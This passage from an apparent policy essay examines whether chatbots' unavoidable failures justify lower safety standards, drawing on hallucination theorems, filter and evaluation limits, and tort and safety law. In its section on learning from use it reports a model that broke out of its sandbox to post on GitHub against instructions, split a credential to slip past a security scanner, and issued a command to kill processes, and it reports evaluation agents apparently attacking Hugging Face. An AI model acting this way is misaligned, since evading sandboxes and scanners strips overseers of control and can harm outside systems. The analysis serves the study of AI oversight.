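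Kalai and Vempala assume that training text contains no errors. Real training text does, which would tend to raise the hallucination rate. But they also assume that each document states at most one fact and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others, and they accept that the minimum rate might be lower in the messier real world. They see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent book and article titles, which usually appear many times in training text. Invented references are nevertheless among the most notorious hallucinations, and they must have another cause, perhaps the models' limited capacity.

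The 20% also applies only to statements about birthdays, which few replies contain. If one reply in 10,000 stated a birthday and 20% of those were false, users would see 2 false birthdays per 100,000 replies. Even that figure assumes that a finished chatbot behaves like a base model. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 shows that its calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

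### Chatbots that decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would never hallucinate. It looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system would imitate human writing poorly, and so would be badly calibrated, but users don't ask a chatbot to imitate how people write about facts such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

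Finished chatbots still guess. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a developer asks two models for 1,000 birthdays that neither model knows. The first guesses every time, getting about 3 right and stating about 997 falsehoods. The second declines every time and states no falsehoods. If the developer gives one point for each right answer and none for anything else, the first model scores about 3 and the second scores 0. A developer who chooses by score would therefore choose the first model, despite its false answers.

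Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and deducting points for wrong answers based on that threshold. For a confidence threshold *t*, the deduction is *t*/(1 − *t*), so at a threshold of 90% a model loses 9 points for each wrong answer. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, while one that is 60% sure should decline, because it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points. At that threshold, the model that guessed at 1,000 birthdays would score about −8,970.

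*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also criticises benchmarks for rewarding guesses, and adds that training can encourage fabrication when reward signals favour long, confident answers. Giving a model a search engine helps, but the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

This explanation rests on incentives, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced hallucination. A chatbot also has to recognise what it doesn't know before it can decline to answer. Several studies suggest that models often carry usable signs of this, but a cautious model will still refuse some questions it would have answered correctly, which makes it less useful. Still, much of the hallucination left in chatbots probably depends on developers' methods and the trade-offs they accept, both of which they can change.

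### Wrong on infinitely many questions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training or prompts. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Suppose an endless numbered list of models includes all those in use today, and a second endless numbered list contains yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that the correct answer to each question is the opposite of the answer given by the model with the same number. If model 1 answers "yes" to question 1, for example, the correct answer is "no". Every model then gets at least one question wrong. If the questions are open-ended, each correct answer can differ from the answers of all the models up to that number, so that the correct answer to question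 10 differs from those of models 1 to 10. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

The mathematician chose these correct answers to contradict the models, and nobody has shown that the correct answers to users' questions follow such a pattern. Xu and colleagues do name some ordinary-looking tasks that no current model could complete, such as listing every string of *n* letters that uses only *a* and *b*. There are 8 such strings for three letters but more than a quadrillion for 50. A chatbot can't write out the longer list, but it can say that it can't, and few users would call that answer a hallucination.

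This result depends largely on how Xu and colleagues define hallucination. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets even one of the infinitely many possible questions wrong, so a chatbot that makes one mistake in a century counts as hallucinating, just as one that gets every other reply wrong does. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem doesn't cover models that draw on outside sources such as databases and search engines, as popular chatbots now do.

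Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many wrong, but users will get a wrong answer only about once in every million questions they ask.

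Suzuki and colleagues also prove that a developer can make the probability of hallucination as small as it likes, given enough correct training examples drawn from the same mix of questions that users ask. Their proof uses a program that memorises the examples, though they don't recommend building it. The program can need an enormous amount of data, because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters.

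Their result is a good answer to Xu and colleagues. It shows that when a chatbot hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or training, not the diagonal argument. But it doesn't show that a real company could reach a very low rate with the data it has. A survey, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes from Xu and colleagues' proof that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination instead of eliminating it. That is reasonable advice, but the proof doesn't establish how far they can reduce it.

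### Attacks, filters and hidden triggers

Similar arguments exist for harmful behaviour. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) presents a proof, within a particular theoretical framework, that for any behaviour a model has some chance of showing, there are prompts that will bring it out, and that longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

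The theorem shows that such prompts exist, but not how often ordinary users would write one or how long an attacker would take to find one. Both can change a great deal while the theorem stays true. For example, Gray Swan's hidden instructions succeeded less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer can also put a filter between the model and the user. A perfect filter would block every forbidden reply and pass every permitted one. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that could produce any text, such a filter exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule.

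A filter can always check a reply against a list of banned phrases, but it may not be able to check a rule about what a program will do when it runs. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to write programs that delete users' files. Someone asks for a program that searches for a number with some unusual property and deletes the user's files if it finds one. To apply the rule, the filter has to determine whether the search will ever succeed. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For a rule of this kind, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks every forbidden reply must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

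Amer and colleagues state that their theorem gives no minimum above zero for the average error. Like Xu and colleagues' theorem, it counts possible texts, and a filter could be wrong about infinitely many programs that nobody ever asks for. They add that perfect filtering remains possible in principle if replies have a maximum length. They also point out that a monitor that sees each of an agent's actions before it happens can stop every attempt to delete a file without having to predict what the whole program will do.

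*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines what testers can learn when they see only a model's replies, not its internal workings. Suppose one model never fails and another fails whenever a user writes in a certain abusive style. That style appears in one test prompt in a million but in 1% of real conversations. In a test of 10,000 prompts, there is a 99% chance that it never appears, in which case the two models give identical results. In use, the second model fails 1,000 times per 100,000 replies. Srivastava's formula implies that any method of estimating the failure rate from this test will be off by an average of at least about 250 failures per 100,000 replies for one of the two models.

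The proof describes a worst case and doesn't show that any real chatbot has such a trigger. It also assumes that testers have no access to real use. A developer that replays its users' conversations does have that access, so it would encounter the abusive style about as often in testing as in use, unless the style was new. Positive guarantees also depend on testing resembling use. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for models that grade other models' replies, but it holds only while test and use draw on the same mix of material. A developer has to recalculate the guarantee when that mix changes.

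### Why a minimum above zero settles little

Suppose two chatbot services each send one billion replies a day. The first fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies, which amounts to 100,000 bad replies a day. The second fails ten times as often, which amounts to 1 million. A proof that the failure rate can't be zero applies equally to both services, and to a third that sends only one bad reply a day.

To show that 100 per 100,000 was unavoidable, the second company would need to prove that the rate could not have been much lower. The proof would have to cover the same kind of failure, the same mix of conversations, and a chatbot with the same tools and freedom to decline. None of the theorems above comes near this. Kalai and Vempala's comes closest because it gives a percentage, but that percentage applies to base models writing about arbitrary facts.

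A failure rate is much easier to prove avoidable than unavoidable, because one comparable system with a lower rate is enough. In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm less than half as often when it had the instructions that users' agents normally receive. The model was the same in both cases, so the higher rate was avoidable.

Failure rates in ChatGPT have also both risen and fallen within months. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half, while fabricated facts became about 20% more common and lying about tools more than tripled. A mathematical limit that applies to all language models can't explain such large changes from one model to the next.

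GPT-5.2 may have lied about tools less often partly because it used them less. If so, matching its rate could mean giving up something users value. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats the limit as a trade-off of this sort. It derives a curve showing the best score for good behaviour that a developer can achieve for a given amount of change to the original model. In experiments on safety and summarisation, the simple method of having the model write several replies and a scoring model pick the best came close to the curve. The curve assumes that the scores perfectly capture what people want, which no real scoring method does. Even with perfect scores, it would not give a single unavoidable failure rate, because the developer still has to choose a point on it.

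## Whether unavoidable imperfection justifies a lower standard

Nobody can promise a chatbot that never fails, and some people see this as a reason to ask less of the companies that build chatbots. Their argument has four steps:

1. Testing cannot remove every failure from a chatbot.
2. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.
3. So nobody can require developers to release only chatbots that never fail.
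4. So developers should have to do roughly as well as they do now.

Few people spell out all four steps, but those who answer criticism by saying that all models make mistakes rely on something like them.

### From the impossible to the usual

The first step of the argument is true, since even a very long test can miss a rare failure. But developers can also add a filter, remove a dangerous tool or have the chatbot decline certain requests, so they may still be able to prevent a failure that testing can't rule out.

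Philosophers call the second step "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Immanuel Kant. We don't blame someone who can't swim for failing to swim out to a drowning child. The principle excuses less than it seems to, because people can be responsible for their own inability. A driver who speeds through a village may be unable to stop when a child steps out, but could have driven more slowly. Similarly, a company that offers a chatbot to 500 million people can't read all their conversations, but it chose how many people to serve.

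The principle also concerns what people must do, and has little bearing on who should pay when something goes wrong. A society can ask a company to compensate people for harm it could not have prevented, on the grounds that the company earns money from the product and can spread the cost.

The third step is weaker than it looks. A company can always obey the rule "release nothing that might fail" by releasing nothing. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes a similar point in *ALARP "at a glance"*, which tells its new staff that they have to accept some risk from any activity because the only way to remove all of it is to stop the activity. The sensible objection to a zero-failure rule is therefore that it would deprive people of a useful product. This objection rests on costs and benefits, which have to be weighed for every other standard too.

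The fourth step doesn't follow at all. Suppose a new chatbot will answer 10 million medical questions a month, and gives dangerous advice in 40 of every 100,000 answers. Its developer has several choices besides perfection:

| Choice | Dangerous answers from the new chatbot in the first month |
|---|---|
| Release it to everyone | 4,000 |
| Release it to everyone, with a second model that catches 60% of dangerous answers | 1,600 |
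| Release it to 5% of users | 200 |
| Release it to 5% of users, with the second model | 80 |
| Delay it for a month | 0 |

"Zero is impossible" implies "4,000 is acceptable" only if developers can't reasonably do better than they do now. That is a factual claim, which may be true of one failure and false of another. It was false of the unintended harm GPT-5.6 Sol caused in workplace tests, because the usual instructions cut that harm by more than half. If present practice set the standard, companies could also lower it by all dropping the same test.

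### The case for learning from use

People who favour flexible standards have better arguments than the claim that flaws are unavoidable. OpenAI has made the fullest case, arguing for iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it and improving the next one.

Part of the case is that some problems appear only in use. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. It spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but still concluded in *Our approach to AI safety* that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote "We can't predict every issue" and added that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

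In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI thinks that if AI instead became far more powerful in a single step, developers could learn little from today's systems and would do best to treat them with great caution.

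Delaying a release can also harm users. In the example above, suppose the old chatbot gives dangerous advice in 60 of every 100,000 medical answers. If the developer holds back the new one for a month, users get 6,000 dangerous answers instead of 4,000. Releasing the new one to 5% of users only reduces the total to 5,900. OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it expected to respond better on mental health than GPT-5.5.

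Strict rules can also make users less safe by helping careless companies. If a careful developer delays a release by six months to meet a standard that a careless rival ignores, users may move to the rival.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains OpenAI's best evidence that use reveals what tests miss. It describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first gave to a limited number of its own staff. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. During an internal evaluation, someone told it to report its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment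 meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results on GitHub.

In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to look for other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. OpenAI's usual checks examined one action at a time, and each of these actions could look acceptable by itself.

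OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

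This episode is good evidence for trying a model on a few people under supervision, but much weaker evidence for releasing one to everyone, since OpenAI found these problems without a general release. OpenAI expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might limit them to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only what they helped make. It also warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones trained differently.

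Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, supports gradual release but disputes the company's account of it. In a post, OpenAI had presented its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of its old, more cautious approach. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting history. He maintains that GPT-2 did call for caution and that OpenAI's release of it was fully consistent with iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can learn from use and still be careful, so the value of learning from use isn't enough to determine how low the standard should be.

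The argument about delay works only when the new model is safer than the old one, and a developer has to measure both to know that. It also covers only the failures the developer knows about. In the example, releasing the new chatbot with the second model leads to 1,600 dangerous answers, fewer than any other choice. The harm of waiting is therefore a reason to release quickly, but not to leave out the check.

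A rule can also bind careless rivals. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the Union if the manufacturer is based elsewhere. The rules don't cover companies that don't sell there, so the worry about rivals is more justified when a rule applies in only one country or when one company makes a promise alone.

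### The case for strictness

People who want strict standards argue that when a company releases a chatbot early, it gets the revenue and learns from the failures, while users bear the risk. Users choose to use the chatbot, but few can judge that risk, because system cards seldom include its failure rate in ordinary use. The risk also falls on people and organisations that never chose to use these systems, such as a man whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, or the organisations that AI agents broke into during tests in 2026.

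A chatbot's mistakes are also less varied than people's. If a doctor misremembers a dose, the mistake affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague will probably remember the dose correctly. A chatbot that gets the dose wrong may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. HSE tells its inspectors that society objects more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and that judgements about safety measures should account for this. A fault in a very popular model is more like the single large accident.

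The usual answer is that central control also makes faults easier to repair. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o for all its users in about 24 hours, whereas nobody could retrain every doctor in a day. This helps only once someone has noticed the fault. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days, but a chatbot might recommend slightly wrong drug doses for months before anyone noticed.

Some effects of a failure remain after the developer fixes it. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its long-running model had made, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one submitted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody was hurt, since the post contained only a better way to train a small model. If it had contained customers' passwords, other participants would have seen them before OpenAI closed it.

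Even limited use inside a company doesn't always protect outsiders, because a limited trial keeps harm small only if the limits hold. On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, it worked out that agents in one of its own evaluations had probably attacked Hugging Face.

These arguments don't support being equally strict about every fault. A company can reasonably learn from use that its chatbot mentions goblins too often, because users can see the fault, it does little harm and the company can correct it later. It should not rely on use to discover that the chatbot helps people make weapons, because one success may be enough to cause serious harm that no update can undo. The case for strictness over learning from use is strongest where harm is severe, hard to notice or permanent.

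### Reasonable care

Courts and safety regulators have long dealt with unavoidable harm, so their rules are a useful check on the four-step argument. Negligence is the most lenient of these rules. An injured person generally has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A company that took every reasonable precaution is not negligent, even if someone was hurt.

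To this extent, negligence law follows "ought implies can", but it doesn't accept the argument's last step. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable after barges sank in a storm. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather forecast, but the owners argued that few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device.

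Hand later put the test as a formula. A defendant should take a precaution if its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a check on drug doses would cost a chatbot company £3 million a year and prevent harm worth £2 million. By this formula, the company may skip it. If the check cost £1 million, skipping it would be careless, whatever other companies did.

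British lawyers are still working out how these rules apply to chatbots. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft legal statement that covers chatbots that make false statements and professionals who rely on AI. The consultation closed in February 2026.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British workplace safety law is stricter about cost. Employers must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", both for workers and for members of the public affected by the work. Regulators don't use this standard to approve chatbots, but it was made for activities that can't be perfectly safe, so it suits the question well.

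The main definition comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and can leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE stresses that employers start with a duty to adopt the measure and have to show why they shouldn't.

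This test would therefore probably require the dose check that would cost £3 million to prevent £2 million of harm, since a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for what counts as gross, but it allows a higher ratio of cost to benefit for greater risks. In its two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not be.

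Several of HSE's rules are relevant to the four-step argument. A practice that the whole industry follows may still fail to meet the duty. A company can't argue that it is too small or too poor to afford a measure. If several measures are reasonably practicable, it must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. And if new technology makes a higher standard practicable, what used to be good practice may no longer be enough.

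HSE also protects companies from excessive demands. They need to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, and a standard doesn't become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. If one chatbot company achieves a lower failure rate than another, that proves the lower rate is possible, but the second company can still argue that reaching it would be grossly disproportionate.

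HSE's reading of the law has critics. SHP, a publication for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces. A court might therefore give cost more weight than HSE does. Even then, a company that can't remove a risk would still have to reduce it until the next measure isn't worth its cost.

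### Unavoidably unsafe products

American law comes closest to a special rule for products that can't be made safe. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, makes sellers liable for harm from a product in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user (quoted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*). This is strict liability, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

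A note to the section, known as comment k, makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe products". The text, which the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site reproduces, gives the rabies vaccine of the time as its main example. The vaccine could have very serious side effects, but untreated rabies invariably led to death, so selling the vaccine was fully justified. The seller escapes strict liability on several conditions:

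- People don't yet know how to make the product safe for its ordinary use.
- The seller has prepared it properly.
- It comes with proper directions and warnings.
- Its benefits justify the risk.

The exception also covers new and experimental drugs that nobody has used for long enough to be sure they are safe, provided that experience so far justifies selling them. This part of the exception most resembles the case for learning from use.

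A chatbot company would find the conditions hard to meet. In Arkansas, according to JD Supra, the seller has to prove that no feasible alternative design would achieve the product's purpose at less risk. Courts there compare the risk avoided, the costs and benefits of both designs and their relative safety. A company would struggle to prove its case if its previous chatbot did the same job with fewer dangerous answers. In Colorado, according to *Unavoidably Unsafe (Comment k)*, the defence refers to the "highest known scientific and technical standards", which most sellers fall well short of.

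The benefit would also be hard to show for the product as a whole, because someone who wants a wedding speech or needs to know a drug dose can usually get help elsewhere, whereas a patient bitten by a rabid dog had no alternative to the vaccine. Hoffman (1993), in *Unavoidably Unsafe Products*, found that courts had mostly applied the exception to pharmaceuticals. He also notes that they have read it to excuse sellers for not warning of scientifically unknowable dangers.

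Some scholars reject the exception. Page, in *Generic Product Risks*, argues for strict liability for risks that come from a product's design or nature, and finds comment k too ambiguous to be useful. Hallucination is such a risk because it comes from how language models work and affects every copy. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has since superseded section 402A. But Restatements are not binding by themselves, and some states still follow comment k.

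Unavoidability exempts a qualifying seller from strict liability, provided the seller prepares the product properly, warns people and shows that its benefits justify the risk. Saying that the product can't be perfect would satisfy none of these conditions.

### Defects that nobody could discover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable if it is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software includes cloud services and that companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

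The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state has to write it into national law, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany published its act on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft, though its government expected to meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). In late October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage.

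A manufacturer can escape liability through the development-risk defence by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That depends on the most advanced knowledge anyone could obtain, not on what the company itself knew, according to the directive's recitals (its opening explanatory notes) in the text published by the Council of the EU.

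This defence covers defects that developers couldn't have discovered, whereas the four-step argument is about the difficulty of removing them. Developers have known for years that chatbots invent facts and that hidden instructions in web pages can mislead them. They may be unable to prevent these failures completely, but they can't claim that the failures were undiscoverable. Their better argument would be that the chatbot isn't defective, because the public has no right to expect one that never errs. The directive supports this argument a little, since under it a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

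The defence may also shrink as developers learn. Knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product counts against the defence, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it for years. The company also usually cannot avoid liability by proving that a defect arose after release if its own software or updates caused it. Published methods such as deployment simulation add to what a developer could have discovered. Courts will have to decide how to treat a defect that only a full release could have revealed. A company that relies on learning from use might call such a defect undiscoverable, but it would lose the defence once that use revealed the defect, which would happen soon.

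Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Also under the recitals, a long list of warnings doesn't make a defective product safe, so a line under the chat box saying the chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough. On this point the directive is stricter than comment k, under which a proper warning can help excuse the seller.

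Member states can abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. They can also keep older national rules that do so. But only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use purely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. Someone who only loses money by following a chatbot's advice can't claim under these rules.

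Britain is considering similar changes. In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposed counting software and AI systems as products and keeping the existing defences but updating them for digital products. According to Freshfields, the review was to consider whether the defence based on the state of knowledge still suits software that companies can keep updating. The proposals are not yet law, and the consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

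### A rare failure after careful testing

Suppose a developer replays 300,000 recent conversations through a new chatbot, has doctors try to mislead it and finds nothing seriously wrong. After release, about once in 2 million conversations, the chatbot confuses two medicines with similar names when a user switches languages halfway through a question. The replay had about a 14% chance of including even one such case. The service handles 10 million conversations a day, so the error happens about five times a day, and before long someone takes the wrong medicine and is badly hurt.

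The argument from imperfection is strongest here, because the developer looked hard for failures, this one was too rare for its test to catch, and more testing of the same kind would have been very expensive. A court deciding a negligence claim might well find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

Whether the failure was foreseeable, however, depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody foresaw this particular mix of languages and names. But pharmacists have long known that similar drug names cause mistakes, and many people mix languages, so the developer could have foreseen that the chatbot might confuse two drug names. It could have written a few thousand questions about pairs of similar names instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. Targeted tests like these can easily find a failure that is rare in ordinary conversations.

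That distinction would matter even more under the European directive. The developer would have to prove that the most advanced methods could not have found the defect, and a low failure rate would not prove that. The developer might still win by persuading the court that the public can't expect a chatbot to be safer than one error in 2 million conversations. If it lost, it would have to pay compensation even if it hadn't been careless. This seems fair as a form of insurance, since the developer can spread the cost over millions of users and the injured person can't.

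Whatever the legal liability for the first injury, the developer's duty changes once it learns of the failure. If it notices and repairs the fault in two days, the chatbot will have confused the medicines about ten times, compared with about 150 times if this takes a month. The developer may have been unable to prevent the early cases, but it could prevent most of the later ones by watching for complaints and keeping the previous version ready. A company therefore has to do more after release when it can learn less beforehand.

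### A known failure that nobody measured

The flattering GPT-4o update is different because OpenAI knew of the risk but had no release test for it. OpenAI can't predict every issue, but it had predicted this one, so unpredictability doesn't justify a lower standard here.

OpenAI's best defence is that it knew of many possible problems and couldn't measure them all. HSE accepts something similar when it tells inspectors not to make employers formally address every hazard in a workplace. But this excuses a company only for the hazards it had good reason to postpone testing for. A developer could show that it had good reason by keeping a list of known problems, noting how serious each might be, what a test would cost and why it decided to wait. OpenAI would have found it hard to justify waiting to test for flattery. It began adding such tests to its release process within about a week of the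 update, which suggests that they had been practicable all along.

Most users of the flattering model would have had no legal claim, since empty praise is not an injury. If someone had become seriously ill after the model encouraged them to stop taking their medication, they would still have had to prove that its reply caused the illness, which could be difficult. But OpenAI could hardly have argued that the flattery was unforeseeable, or that it was undiscoverable under rules like the new European ones. It also could not easily have argued that the flattery was unavoidable under comment k, because the previous version of GPT-4o, which it restored a few days later, was a feasible alternative.

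Punishing companies for failures they knew about could discourage them from looking for risks or recording them. A cautious lawyer might advise staff to stop discussing risks in writing, or to skip a test whose results could later be used in court. The European directive reduces this incentive in two ways. A company gains nothing from ignorance, because the development-risk defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. And if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence under a court order, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

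## The standards developers can be held to

Liability rules mostly apply after someone has been hurt. A regulator, a large customer or the company itself can also set a standard that a chatbot must meet before release and while people are using it. The standard can cap the rate of misbehaviour, prescribe the testing, require forecasts that someone later scores, define when the company must withhold or withdraw a model, or require a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

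The same example illustrates all five standards. A company wants to replace its chatbot's model but worries that the new one will tell people to stop taking prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. The chatbot writes 20 million replies about health each month, and the current model gives this advice in 4 of every 100,000 of them. All the numbers for this company are invented.

### A maximum misbehaviour rate

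A regulator might allow at most 5 such replies per 100,000 health replies. The company replays 300,000 health conversations with the new model and its grader flags 9 replies, a rate of 3 per 100,000. The measured rate is under the limit, but a model with a true rate of 5.2 would produce 9 or fewer about one time in 20, so the company can't be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5. The regulator has to say whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the highest rate consistent with the test result at 95% confidence. If it applies to the highest rate, the model would pass only with 8 or fewer flagged replies.

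The company can also improve the figure without improving the model. It could report bad replies as a share of all replies instead of health replies. If one in 20 of the chatbot's replies is about health, the same 9 bad replies then come to 0.15 per 100,000. It could also use a lenient grader, or a definition too narrow to count "you could try doing without it" as a bad reply. To prevent this, an outside auditor would have to set the definition and choose the grader in advance, and independently grade a sample of conversations, which means reading private conversations about people's health. Users can't check the figure themselves, because someone who gets one bad reply can't tell from it how common bad replies are.

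A limit also gives a company that already meets it no reason to lower its rate further, say from 3 per 100,000 to 1, even if that would be cheap. The British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would give the company a reason to do so.

### A required testing process

The regulator could instead specify the tests a company must run. For example, it could require the company to replay 300,000 recent health conversations, have ten doctors spend a week trying to draw out bad advice, and ask the model 2,000 questions about medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly. An auditor can check most of this from the company's records, and nobody has to agree on an acceptable rate of bad advice. Required testing can also cover things that are hard to count, such as a tester's sense that something is slightly wrong with a model.

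Under this rule, a company can do all the required work and still release a bad model. OpenAI ran its usual checks on the flattering version of GPT-4o before releasing it. A company can also choose easy questions, or keep testing new versions until one passes. A version with a true rate of exactly 5 flags per 100,000 replies has about a 4% chance of passing a test that allows at most 8 flags in 300,000. If the company tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 32%. The rule should therefore require the company to record every run and to retest the version it chooses on fresh conversations.

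### Forecasts scored after release

Under this standard, the company files a forecast of 3 bad replies per 100,000 and gives a 90% chance that the rate will fall between 2 and 5. In the month after release, it grades a million health replies and finds 70 bad ones, or 7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 2.3 times the forecast. A forecast that the rate would stay at the old model's 4 per 100,000 would have been closer.

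Unlike a prediction evaluation, this standard covers real use. Anyone can compare the two published numbers, but outsiders have to trust the second unless an auditor regrades a sample. A company could protect its record by giving a range as wide as 0 to 50, forecasting only behaviours that hardly change, or changing the grader after release. Scoring rules can penalise wide ranges, and a regulator can require the same list of behaviours and the same grader each time.

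A scored forecast helps a regulator decide how far to trust the next one, though it doesn't limit harm. If a forecast was off by a factor of 2.3, the regulator could hold the next model to a forecast of about 2 instead of 5.

### A rule for withholding or withdrawing a model

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes if-then commitments for dangerous capabilities. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. In the primer's main example, if a model can guide someone through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that a determined user can't get that advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model. Because tests may understate what a model can do, the primer suggests acting when a model seems to be approaching the capability.

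A rule for behaviour can work the same way. Our company promises to restore the old model if its grader flags more than 60 in any million graded health replies. A model exactly at the limit of 5 per 100,000 would average 50, so the rule leaves some room for chance. The new model's 70 would trigger it. How many people get bad advice before that happens depends on how fast the company grades. If it grades every health reply, it reaches a million in about a day and a half, after about 70 bad replies. If it grades one in 20, it needs a month, and the chatbot will have written about 1,400 bad replies by then.

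Unless a company publishes its counts, outsiders can see whether it has withdrawn a model but can't tell whether it should have. The company can delay or avoid a withdrawal by grading slowly or by describing a wide release as a trial. If the withdrawal rule is voluntary, the company can also rewrite it just before it applies.

### A safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power already use them. Our company might claim that the new model's advice will seriously harm no more than two people a month, and argue as follows:

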